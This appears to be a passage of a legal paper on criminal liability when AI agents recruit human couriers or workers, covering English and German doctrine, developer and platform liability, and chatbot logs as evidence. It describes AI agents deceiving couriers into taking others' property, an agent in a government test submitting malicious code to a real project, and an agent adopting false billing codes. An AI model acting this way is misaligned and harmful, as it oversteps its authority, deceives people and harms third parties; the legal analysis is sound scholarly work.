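Accessory liability does not require the user and the courier to have agreed on anything. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, the prosecution does not have to prove that an accessory's encouragement made any difference. If a court treats the AI agent's message as the user's, then offering £400 through the agent to someone willing to steal for that money is encouragement. If the user wanted only a camera for the evening, as in variant B, there is no human accessory, and the courier alone is guilty.

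In *R v Chail* (2023), the defendant knew what he was doing, and his only encouragement came from software. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had joined Replika, an app that lets people create artificial companions, and had told his companion, Sarai, about his purpose.

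*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a human who had sent Sarai's messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. It quotes Sarai, the chatbot, as replying "That's very wise" when Chail said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. But it wrongly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace, and it says the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

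The sentencing remarks in *Rex -and- Jaswant Singh Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) do not find that Chail's Replika chatbot caused his crime. Chail had conceived the plan in early 2021 and had applied for police and military jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. One psychiatrist thought that his lonely and suicidal state made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement, and another thought that its supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. The judge recorded both opinions, and also recorded that the chatbot had reassured Chail when he asked about acting earlier than planned. It had also told him that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted that he gave up when he remembered this.

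Chail pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign, carrying an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. The judge accepted that he was psychotic by the day of the offences but still considered his responsibility significant, because he had formed the plan before he became ill. The judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital, and a further five on licence.

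Encouragement can make someone an accessory without causing the crime, so the paper's mistake about causation does not defeat its argument. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime, and the remarks identify no human behind the chatbot who intended this. Chail was also not an innocent agent, because he knew whom he meant to kill and had chosen the target himself, whereas the courier in variant A does not know that there is a victim.

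### Helpers who are guilty of something less

A recruited person may know enough to be guilty of one crime but not of the more serious crime that someone else intends. vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* gives an example based on the House of Lords' decision in *R v Howe* (1987). One person hands another a loaded gun, says it contains blanks, and encourages them to frighten a third by firing it. The shooter knows that the victim has a serious heart condition but does not know that the bullets are real. When the shot kills the victim, the shooter is guilty of manslaughter and the supplier of the gun is guilty of murder.

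English law previously took a different view. In *Richards* (1974), a woman got two men to beat up her husband, and they injured him less seriously than she had intended. The men were guilty only of unlawful wounding, so the Court of Appeal reduced her conviction to match. The House of Lords disapproved of *Richards* in *Howe*. Alldridge thinks adding the instigator's state of mind to the helper's act produces a false indictment, because it accuses her of procuring a more serious offence that nobody committed. His objection is weaker in the shooting example, where the victim is dead and the person who supplied the gun intended to kill.

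Suppose, in the camera example, that the AI agent tells the courier that the photographer's friends are playing a prank and will return the camera in an hour. The courier knows that the camera belongs to someone else and that the owner has not agreed, but does not intend to deprive the owner of it permanently. That is not theft in England, which has no general offence of borrowing things without permission. A user who plans to keep the camera can still be the perpetrator, and the courier is an innocent agent despite knowing whose camera it is. According to Hefendehl, German lawyers still need a category for helpers who deliberately take something without the further intention that theft requires, though a reform in 1998 made such cases rare.

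### The perpetrator behind the perpetrator

German law normally treats someone who gets a fully responsible person to commit a crime as an instigator. But in some cases courts convict both as perpetrators, and writers call the one in the background the *Täter hinter dem Täter* (the perpetrator behind the perpetrator).

Whether someone who deceives a helper counts as an indirect perpetrator depends largely on what the helper is mistaken about. Suppose someone persuades a man to beat up a rival by falsely claiming that the rival is sleeping with his wife. The man is mistaken only about his reason for the beating and knows what he is doing, so the liar is an instigator. Suppose instead that someone persuades him to put a drug in a drink by saying that it causes a few hours of stomach pain, when it actually causes days of cramps and a hospital stay. A minority of writers would call the liar an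 indirect perpetrator because the liar alone controls the extra harm. Most would not, because the helper is already fully responsible for poisoning the drink.

The Federal Court of Justice went further in the Cat King case of 1988. In Hefendehl's account, a woman convinced an impressionable police officer that an evil being called the Cat King threatened the world. Jealous of her former boyfriend's wife, she told the officer that the Cat King demanded the wife as a human sacrifice and would otherwise destroy millions of people. The officer knew that killing the wife would be murder and looked for a way out, but decided that her life weighed less than millions of others. He stabbed her and fled when passers-by came to help, and she survived.

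The court convicted the officer of attempted homicide. He had wrongly thought that he was allowed to sacrifice one life for many, but he could have avoided the mistake by examining his conscience and consulting someone he trusted. The court also convicted the woman as an indirect perpetrator because she had controlled him through his mistaken belief that the killing was lawful. Whether he could have avoided the mistake did not affect her liability. Critics object that a person cannot control someone who is fully responsible for their own act.

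A user could deliberately set up an AI agent to maintain such a story for weeks. Under the court's reasoning, the user could be the perpetrator even though the person who believed the story was also guilty. An English court would reach much the same result by convicting the believer as perpetrator and the user as accessory. Chail's conversations with the chatbot Sarai were different, because he brought his plan to it and nobody had designed it to give him one.

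German courts also recognise control through an organisation. In a case about shootings at the Berlin Wall, the Federal Court of Justice convicted members of East Germany's National Defence Council as indirect perpetrators of a killing by a border guard, without deciding whether the guard was fully responsible. According to Roxin, someone at the top of such an apparatus needs only to give an order, because another person will carry it out if the first refuses. An AI agent with a long list of couriers has similar control, since it can message the next courier if one refuses. But couriers on an ordinary platform can refuse without consequence, and most supporters of the theory apply it to states or mafia-like organisations that operate outside the law, so it would be a stretch to apply it to a delivery app.

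### When the receptionist refuses

In variant D, the courier asks for the camera and the receptionist refuses to hand it over. Like the maintainer who rejected an AI agent's malicious code, the receptionist stops the plan at the last step. The courier, who believed the story, has committed no crime.

If the user intended a theft, the obvious charge in England is attempted theft. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an intention to commit the offence and an act that is "more than merely preparatory". Asking for the camera at the desk meets that test, and a court can treat the request as the user's for the same reasons it could treat a successful collection as theirs. The charge would stand even if the photographer had taken the camera home that morning, because the Act covers attempts to do the impossible.

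The timing is harder to determine if the plan fails before anyone reaches the studio. The user may have done nothing since typing the instruction, while the AI agent may have spent hours looking for someone to send.

Eisele (2024), in *Strafrecht AT*, discusses a German decision of September 2023 on a similar problem. A woman lived in a women's refuge because she feared sexual assault by her husband. The husband's brother told her 11-year-old son that, once back at the refuge, he should take a sharp knife from the kitchen and kill her in her sleep. He showed the boy a video of a stabbing, said that a child could not go to prison, and promised him sweets and a motorbike. The boy pretended to agree because he was afraid that he would otherwise not see his mother again. She had moved out of the refuge in the meantime, and the boy later told her everything.

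German writers have proposed three starting points for an attempt through another person. On one theory, the attempt begins when the person behind the scenes influences the intermediary, and on another, only when the intermediary starts to commit the offence. On the prevailing view, which the Federal Court of Justice applied, it begins when the person behind the scenes has finished influencing the intermediary and sends them off, expecting them to act soon. If it is uncertain whether or when the intermediary will act, the influence is only preparation. The uncle had left the timing to the boy, who was not due to return for several days, so no attempt had begun.

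The table applies these tests to a user who wants the camera stolen.

| Stage of the errand | Acting on the intermediary | Prevailing German view | Intermediary starts the offence | English test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User types the instruction | No attempt | No attempt | No attempt | Probably preparation |
| AI agent sends a courier the false story | Attempt | Usually no attempt yet | No attempt | Arguable |
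| Courier accepts and sets off at once | Attempt | Attempt | No attempt | Stronger case, but still arguable |
| Courier asks for the camera | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt |

An English prosecutor could rely on Stonehouse to argue that the attempt begins with the user's instruction. Stonehouse was guilty of an attempt although his wife had not yet claimed the insurance money. He had done everything he meant to do himself, and so has a user who types an instruction and does nothing more. But his wife needed no further persuasion, whereas the AI agent must still find a courier, invent a story and make the courier believe it. The decision also predates the 1981 Act. In *R v Geddes* (1996), the Court of Appeal quashed a man's conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached any pupil, although he had been inside a school with a knife, rope and tape. A bare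 instruction to an AI agent is further from the crime than Geddes was. The better view is that the instruction is preparation and that an attempt becomes arguable only once the AI agent has contacted a human.

### Encouragement that leads to nothing

Before an attempt begins, other offences may apply. In the German case, the uncle was guilty of attempted instigation of murder. The court could reach this result only because it first held that he would not have been committing the murder through the boy. It held this even though an 11-year-old cannot be guilty of a crime in Germany, because the uncle had not hidden that the killing was wrong, thought the boy capable of understanding that, and had left the details to him.

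Eisele points out an oddity in the provision on attempted instigation, which does not cover someone who tries to commit a crime through an innocent person. If the court had found that the uncle controlled the boy, the uncle would have escaped punishment for this plan. The same gap could help a user whose AI agent tricks an honest courier into agreeing to deliver a bomb next week. If the police intervene the same day, the attempt has probably not begun, and there has been no attempted instigation because nobody asked the courier to commit a crime knowingly. If the AI agent had asked a willing killer instead, the user could be guilty as soon as the request arrived. The person who deceives the courier is no less dangerous than the one who asks the killer, although other German offences, such as those concerning explosives, might cover the bomb.

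English law avoids this result. Part 2 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, intending to encourage or assist it, whether or not the crime takes place. The person encouraged need not have a guilty mind, as long as the defendant would have had the required fault if they had done the act themselves. For this purpose, the Act assumes that the defendant was able to do it. A user can therefore be guilty of encouraging theft when an AI agent asks an honest courier to collect a stranger's camera, even if the courier declines. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider these offences when they cannot charge the full crime.

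The Act does not fully settle when a user's liability begins. Section 66 covers someone who arranges for another *person* to give the encouragement, so to hold the user liable, a court would again have to treat the AI agent's message as the user's own. If the AI agent refused the instruction immediately, no message would have reached anyone who could commit a theft. The prosecution would then have to argue that typing the instruction was an attempt to encourage theft.

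All of these charges depend on what the user intended or believed. If the user in variant D asked only for a camera by tonight and had no idea that the AI agent would try to take someone else's, there is no attempted theft and no offence of encouraging one.

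## When no human intended the crime

In variant B, the user types "get me a good camera by tonight" and goes into a meeting. The AI agent finds the hire shops closed and sees from the studio's website that a photographer keeps a camera there. It pays the courier £40 to collect the camera and says that the camera belongs to the client. The receptionist hands it over. At six o'clock the user opens the bag and assumes the AI agent has hired the camera, but the agent has arranged neither a hire nor a return.

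### Why nobody is guilty of theft

The courier believed the AI agent and the receptionist believed the courier, so neither was dishonest. The user thought the camera was on hire, and the developer had never heard of the studio. The AI agent had the facts in its files and produced the lie, but a court cannot try an AI agent.

Innocent agency solves the problem in variant A, where the user has a guilty mind but has taken nothing. It does not help in variant B, where the taking is easy to prove but the guilty mind is missing, because no version of the rule provides one.

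A prosecutor might try to establish a guilty mind by combining the user's wish for a camera with the information in the AI agent's files. English courts refuse to combine even the knowledge of several innocent human employees in this way.

A user who finds the photographer's name in the bag after delivery and decides to keep the camera commits theft from then on, like a courier who notices the tag in the van, but a user who returns it promptly does not. The photographer can also sue for conversion, the civil wrong of dealing with someone else's goods as if they were one's own, which does not require dishonesty.

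### Can a careless user procure anything?

English law has no offence of reckless theft, but recklessness is enough for criminal damage. Suppose the camera is in a locked cabinet, and the AI agent tells the courier that the client owns the cabinet and has lost the key. The courier forces the door but is not guilty, because they believe the owner wants it open.

The user is reckless only if they knew the errand might damage someone's property and were unreasonable to take that risk. The House of Lords set this test in *R v G* (2003), a case about two boys who lit newspapers behind a shop without realising that the fire might spread to the building. A user who never imagined that an AI agent might send someone to break a lock is not reckless, however foolish that may be, but a user whose agent did the same thing last month probably is.

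Even a reckless user may not have *procured* the damage. In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 1 of 1975)*, a case about secretly adding alcohol to a driver's drinks, the Court of Appeal said that to procure means "to produce by endeavour". The user in variant B has not endeavoured to get a cabinet forced open, and has procured at most the delivery of a camera. In *Millward*, however, the employer deliberately sent his worker out with the tractor, though he did not intend the fatal accident. A person can therefore intend someone else's conduct but have a lesser degree of fault about its consequences. A user who types "have someone get that cabinet open" procures the forcing of the door, and could arguably be guilty if they were reckless about whose cabinet it was.

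The Model Penal Code is more favourable to the prosecution because it requires only the culpability needed for the offence itself, which may be recklessness.

An English prosecutor may not need the doctrine, because criminal damage is a crime of result, like the murder in *Michael*, and it is enough that the user caused the damage. This makes the responsibility gap narrower for damage and injury than for theft. The prosecution would still have to show that a broken cabinet was not too remote from a request for a camera.

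A defendant can commit gross negligence manslaughter without being aware of any risk. Suppose the AI agent tells the courier to unbolt a camera from a ceiling rig, and the camera falls and kills the receptionist. The prosecution must prove that the user owed the receptionist a duty of care and caused the death by breaching it. It must also prove that the breach created a serious, obvious and foreseeable risk of death, and was bad enough to be criminal.

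*R v Rose* (2017) makes this difficult. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist who had failed to examine images of a boy's eyes that showed signs of the condition that later killed him. It held that the jury should consider what a reasonable person would have foreseen with the information she had, not with what she would have learned by doing her job properly. By the same reasoning, a message about the rig in the AI agent's log does not count against a user who never opened the log. This reasoning rather rewards inattention, although a user who already has reason to worry about the errand cannot rely on it so easily.

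A user can also acquire a duty to act after the errand has begun. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had accidentally created the danger and then done nothing about it. If the user learns from a notification at half past five that a courier is about to force open a cabinet, the user should cancel the errand or call the studio. A user who ignores the notification could be guilty of criminal damage, even though the original request was innocent.

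### Whom people blame

A jury must often decide whether a user could foresee what the AI agent would do. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how lay people judge a case much like variant B. Fifty people in the UK and the United States read about an AI system that chose to hack bank accounts after a user told it to generate money. They then rated the user and the system from 0 to 100.

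| Average rating | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the losses | 42 | 80 |
| Deserves blame | 45 | 78 |
| Could foresee the outcome | 38 | 68 |

In a second study with about 160 people, the researchers varied how much the user had decided. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, average blame was 87 for the user and 47 for the system. When the user set only the goal, the averages were 50 for the user and 74 for the system. Letting the system choose the goal too made little further difference.

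These results would help a defence lawyer in variant B, since participants put most of the blame on the AI agent, which no court can convict. But participants did not clear the user, and their ratings of what the user could foresee varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so a jury might well disagree. Participants also had no directions from a judge, and they rated what the user could have foreseen, not whether the user actually foresaw it.

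The errand in variant B adds a courier to the chain, and none of the studies included a deceived human in that position. The closest study described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user set only an innocent goal, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28. A longer chain may therefore make the user seem less responsible, even if the request is the same.

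### Deliberately vague instructions

A vague request can be innocent, but it can also be a way to get dishonest results without asking for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, had people observe die rolls and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report. Only 12 to 16 per cent chose full honesty when they just had to choose a setting between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit".

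This is good evidence that people cheat more when they don't have to spell it out. A prosecutor could use it to answer the argument that a user who never mentioned a crime cannot have wanted one. But in the experiment the machine could increase profit only by misreporting the rolls, so anyone who chose profit could see that it would do so. An AI agent has many lawful ways to get a camera by tonight. The request in variant B is therefore weak evidence of guilt unless something else made the lawful ways unlikely, such as a budget of £50 for a £3,000 camera or a history of similar deliveries.

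Wilful blindness means avoiding confirmation of a fact that already exists, so it does not quite fit a user who gives a deliberately vague instruction. When the user types the instruction, the AI agent has not yet chosen a camera. The doctrine fits better at six o'clock, when an expensive camera arrives with no invoice or return date and the user decides not to ask.

For the earlier moment, being aware of a mere risk of theft is not enough in England, but in Germany a user who accepted that risk may have had the necessary intention. A user who said "I don't care how you get it" could therefore be convicted of theft in Germany and acquitted in England.

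### The developer

If the user is innocent, a prosecutor may look at the businesses involved. The table lists the closest English offences.

| Candidate | Closest offence | Fault required | Obstacle in variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Assisting an offence, under the Serious Crime Act 2007 | Belief that someone will commit an offence and that the developer's act will assist it | The developer knows only that AI agents sometimes misbehave |
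| Hiring platform | The same | The same | The errand looks like an ordinary delivery |
| Company that uses the AI agent | The offence of a senior manager | Whatever that offence requires of the manager | No manager has committed one |
| Large company that uses the AI agent | Failure to prevent fraud | None in the company, but an associated person must commit fraud | No person has committed fraud |

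*The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer might be liable for criminal negligence if it foresaw that people would use its product for cyberattacks and included no safety features. English law has no general offence of negligence, so the prosecutor would have to find a specific offence that can be committed negligently. If someone has died, that could be gross negligence manslaughter or corporate manslaughter, but neither covers a loss of property such as a missing camera. An organisation commits corporate manslaughter if the way it manages its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but no individual manager has to be guilty.

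Employers also have a duty under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 to protect people outside their workforce from health and safety risks that their business creates, so far as is reasonably practicable. Breaching this duty is an offence even if the employer had no guilty mind. This could matter if a company's AI agent sent strangers up ladders, but the duty does not protect property, such as a camera.

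It is also hard to hold a developer liable for not blocking the AI agent's message when it could have, because the common law usually punishes omissions only where there is a duty to act or a power to control the offender. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), in which a car owner was liable for letting someone drive his car dangerously while he sat in it, but points out that a developer is not in the passenger seat when a user gives instructions. The comparison is closer if the developer's staff are watching the AI agent's messages live and can stop them. But the car owner could be an accessory because he knew of the dangerous driving, whereas in variant B there is no theft for the developer to be an accessory to.

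American prosecutors have occasionally charged manufacturers and owners with reckless homicide or murder. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares disputes over such charges. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, alleging that executives knew of the defect and put costs first, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service and later pleaded guilty.

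The third case concerned Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbour. She had received repeated warnings, and the dogs had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control in about 30 incidents. A California jury convicted her of murder. The state's Supreme Court later explained that she could be guilty of murder only if she had been aware that she was endangering someone's life.

A developer would be closer to Knoller if it had received specific reports of its AI agent sending couriers to take strangers' property and had ignored a practical fix. According to Just Security, the risk of prosecution is low now but likely to rise as the dangers become better understood. That seems right for deaths and injuries, but in a theft case even many warnings would prove only recklessness.

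### The hiring platform

A platform such as RentAHuman clearly assists the errand. To be liable under the Serious Crime Act 2007, it would also have to believe that someone would commit an offence. If it knows only about a £40 delivery, it has no such belief.

American law on aiding and abetting generally requires intent to further the crime. Just Security contrasts the prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx to show how hard this is to prove. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its moderation. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and three others were convicted at trial. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings. It gave the pharmacies the same service as other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

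A hiring site that fails to check who owns a camera resembles FedEx. If its staff advised clients to remove the words "don't tell the receptionist" to get a posting past moderation, the site would begin to resemble Backpage. Weak moderation alone is unlikely to be enough for criminal liability. In the civil case *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court likewise required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing.

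### The company behind the request

Suppose the user is a purchasing manager who wants the camera for work. Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has made a company or partnership guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. An earlier version covered only economic crimes. Under the older common law test, prosecutors had to show that the offender was the company's "directing mind and will", which usually meant a board member.

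The new rule also applies to companies of every size and, as Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains, a good compliance programme is no defence. A company can even be guilty when it is the victim of its manager's crime. But the rule makes a company guilty only of a crime that a human has already committed, so if the purchasing manager is innocent, the company is too. The Act defines a senior manager as "an individual" with a significant role in running the organisation, so a company cannot become guilty through an AI agent, however much of the business the software runs.

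Section 250 would help more in variant A if the manager who ordered the theft were senior enough. Nobody knows how readily prosecutors will use it. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), prosecutors had brought no case under the earlier senior manager test by May 2026, although it had been in force since December 2023.

Other offences punish a company for failing to prevent someone else's bribery, facilitation of tax evasion or, since 1 September 2025, fraud. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits a fraud offence intending to benefit the organisation or those it serves. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The Law Society's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, a guide for solicitors, quotes Home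 Office guidance that an associated person can be an employee, agent or subsidiary. "Agent" here has its private-law meaning, so it does not include software.

Section 199 requires a *person* to have committed the fraud, so a prosecutor would need to show more than that the AI agent's false message looks like fraud and benefited the company. Ordinary theft is also not on the section's list of fraud offences, so the section might not cover even a human employee who stole the camera without deceiving anyone.

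American companies can be liable for the crimes of even junior employees, but the same problem remains. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, imagine a struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent starts using false billing codes to get more money from the government. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and no employee has done so. Peterson and Nolette conclude that the staff were negligent at worst, and that the company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

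Their conclusion is sound for the first false invoice but less secure by the hundredth, because a finance director who sees receipts jump while patient numbers stay the same has a reason to investigate. If the director avoids looking at the billing records, and this amounts to wilful blindness under *Global-Tech*, the company may be guilty through the director.

### If the maintainer had approved the code

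The incident at the UK AI Security Institute raises these questions about real people. If the maintainer had approved the malicious code and it had then damaged the computers of people who installed the software, the maintainer would have been the innocent agent and the institute's staff would have been the users.

The obvious charge in England is under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. Causing an act counts as doing it under that section, so the prosecution might not need innocent agency to hold the staff responsible for what the maintainer did. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised, and the staff did not know that the AI agent was approaching the project.

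The staff wanted the AI agent to hack a simulated network that they were entitled to attack. They therefore had no guilty intention that a court could transfer to a new victim, as the court in Saunders's case transferred his from his intended victim to his child.

If recklessness alone were enough, the case would be harder to decide. AISI says that it gave the AI agent internet access to download tools, and did not foresee that the agent would use it to target real people. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as capabilities advanced. It also had no live monitoring designed for the test. The earlier judgement shows that the institute had thought about risk in general, but recklessness under *R v G* depends on whether particular staff foresaw this kind of harm. OpenAI disclosed a break-in by one of its own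 models the same month, so a prosecutor would ask whether the staff had heard of it before their test.

If the damage had led to a death, for example in a hospital that used the software, gross negligence manslaughter would not require the staff to have foreseen it. But under *Rose*, the jury could consider only the information the staff had when they set up the test, and a deadly failure in a hospital unconnected to the test was probably not an obvious risk then. Anthropic, which developed the model responsible for most of the incident, would be further removed from the death, because it supplied the model to a government tester for authorised work.

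Similar incidents at AI companies have divided American lawyers. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes a former prosecutor as saying that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests AI agents recklessly. A former senior official says that hacking law refers to acts done "knowingly" or "intentionally", and that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the break-ins. Both may be right about different parts of the law. One offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, covers reckless damage, but only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

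By late September 2026, the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of these incidents. Its director suggested that it would focus on people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude the institute and the AI companies. Anyone who now repeats such a test with the same settings will find it much harder to deny that they foresaw the risk. Foreseeing the risk could support a charge based on recklessness, but it would not prove that they knew about a particular unauthorised act.

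### How often is nobody liable?

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* tries to measure the responsibility gap by assessing four parties in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. In the first scenario, a user asks an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and it hires people to run an illegal pyramid scheme. In the second, a user tricks an AI agent into ignoring its safeguards and helping with a bank robbery. In the third, nobody can identify the user. The fourth has several users with no clear leader, and in the fifth, AI agents in a network instruct one another.

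| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Recruited person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent departs from a lawful goal | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Network of AI agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

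The paper concludes that a party is clearly liable in 1 of the 20 outcomes, that liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in 10, and that the party is not liable in 9. Its tables contain one "yes", eight "no" answers, eight conditional answers and three answers of "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The totals match the tables only if "unlikely" counts as conditional and "very unlikely" as not liable.

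The totals also don't measure how often a crime goes unpunished. Each outcome concerns one party in one scenario, so the innocent van driver in a bank robbery counts towards the gap even if the robber goes to prison. Five of the eight "no" answers are for the AI agent, which cannot be liable in any scenario. Of the 15 outcomes for the other parties, only three are a plain "no".

One of those three is the unknown user, whom the paper treats as not liable because nobody can identify them or establish what they intended. But a hidden user who ordered the crime is still guilty, so the problem is a lack of evidence.

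Whether every human could be innocent depends on the scenario. They cannot all be innocent if the user is a criminal. With a group of users or a network of AI agents, they can all be innocent if no user intended a crime and the recruited people suspected nothing. In the first scenario, the user and the developer are innocent from the start, so the answer depends on what the recruited person knew. If that person believed the AI agent, as the courier does in variant B, there is nobody to convict.

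## Proving what the user, the AI agent and the recruited person did and knew

Variants A and B can look identical to the studio, because in both a courier arrives with a false story and leaves with the photographer's camera. A user who ordered the theft can later claim they only asked for a camera by that night. The prosecution must prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt, and most of its evidence will be records that software produced.

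### What the prosecution must prove at each link

In variant A, the prosecution must prove that the person charged as the user gave the instruction and dishonestly intended to get the photographer's camera and keep it. It must also prove that the AI agent sent the false message in carrying out that instruction, but it does not have to prove what the AI agent intended.

Finally, the prosecution must show that the courier took the camera because of the message. An English prosecutor who relies on innocent agency also needs evidence that the courier believed the message, although under *Giannetto* a jury may be able to convict the user without deciding whether the courier did. If the courier is also on trial, the prosecution must prove whatever state of mind that charge requires.

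| Record | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompts | The words someone typed into an account, and when | Someone else may have used the account, and a short request fits both a theft and a hire |
| System instructions, which a developer or business adds to every conversation | What that business told the AI agent to do or avoid | The user may never have seen them, and the AI agent may have ignored them |
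| Tool logs, which list the AI agent's searches, messages and purchases | The order of events and the information the AI agent had | The user may not have read any of it |
| Platform messages | The story the courier received, and any reply | Telephone calls and messages sent elsewhere are missing |
| Payment records | Which account paid, and how much | The card may be stolen or belong to an employer, and £40 is a normal price for a delivery |

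The platform messages are usually the best evidence about the courier, because they contain the words the courier acted on. A court can use them to establish what the courier had read, even though the story in them was false.

An AI agent's statement is harder to use as proof that its contents are true. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* imagines an AI agent telling a worker that its human asked for one thing but it has decided to ask for another, and suggests that this statement could reveal who was responsible. In England, however, if a machine's statement depends on information from a person, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 bars a court from accepting it as evidence of the fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate. The prosecution would therefore need the user's original prompt anyway. An AI agent that has just lied about a camera may also misreport its instructions.

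Account data has a similar limit. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that posters cannot fake RentAHuman's own identifiers, but these record only how a request reached the site, not who thought of the errand. Payments may be a better lead, since 290 of the postings they collected offered dollars or euros and only 13 offered cryptocurrency, though a price in dollars does not establish how anyone paid.

### Chatbot logs in court

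No court appears to have ruled on the logs of an AI agent that recruited someone, but several have dealt with ordinary chatbot conversations. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) reports a *Washington Post* review that found 12 court cases citing chatbot logs in two years. The number is probably higher, since police don't have to present everything they collect.

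In the most detailed ruling, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, a federal judge in New York held that prosecutors could read roughly 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude (Rakoff, 2026). Heppner had used Claude to work out a defence after he learned he was under investigation, and later gave the results to his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home.

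Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege. Judge Rakoff rejected the claim because Claude is not a lawyer and because its developer's privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties, including regulators. The protection for work that lawyers prepare for litigation did not apply either, since Heppner had acted on his own initiative. Rakoff said the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Heppner was convicted at trial of securities fraud and wire fraud in May 2026.

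Other judges have been more protective. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026), a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for a person's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit, treating the records as legal research and protected work product. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists *Warner v Gilbarco* as another decision that protected work done with AI. Neither decision would help the user in variant A much, because an order to fetch a camera is not legal research. The judges' disagreement would matter more if the user asked a chatbot the next morning how to defend against a theft charge.

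A court can also make a company keep logs that it would otherwise delete. Lubbe and Epstein (2025) report in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* that in May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to retain all ChatGPT users' queries for a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* treats this case as authority for making users under investigation preserve their logs. But the judge directed the order at OpenAI in a civil case, so it supports only the narrower point that courts can make providers keep logs.

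Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) traces the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data to *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine. Police often don't need a warrant, because suspects let them look through their phones. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as in the second half of 2024.

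How much a log proves depends on how closely it matches the crime. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Missouri student who wrote to ChatGPT about having smashed several cars. He wrote in the early hours, on the night that someone damaged 17 cars, and asked whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. Such a message refers to the act itself and suggests that the writer knew he was guilty.

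Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations With AI Become Evidence* reports that an 18-year-old in a Virginia murder case had asked Snapchat's chatbot what would happen if he shot people who came onto his property "with hostile intent". He received 25 years for first-degree murder, but the question alone could have come from someone planning a killing or someone worried about self-defence.

Evidence of mood is weaker still. In the Los Angeles trial over the Palisades fire, prosecutors relied partly on ChatGPT logs in which the defendant had generated images of fire and asked why he was always angry. According to AInauten's *Prosecutors used ChatGPT logs as evidence in the Palisades fire trial*, the jury split 10 to 2 in the defence's favour and the judge declared a mistrial. We can't tell from the split how much weight jurors gave the logs, but generating images of fire does not prove that the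 defendant started the fire.

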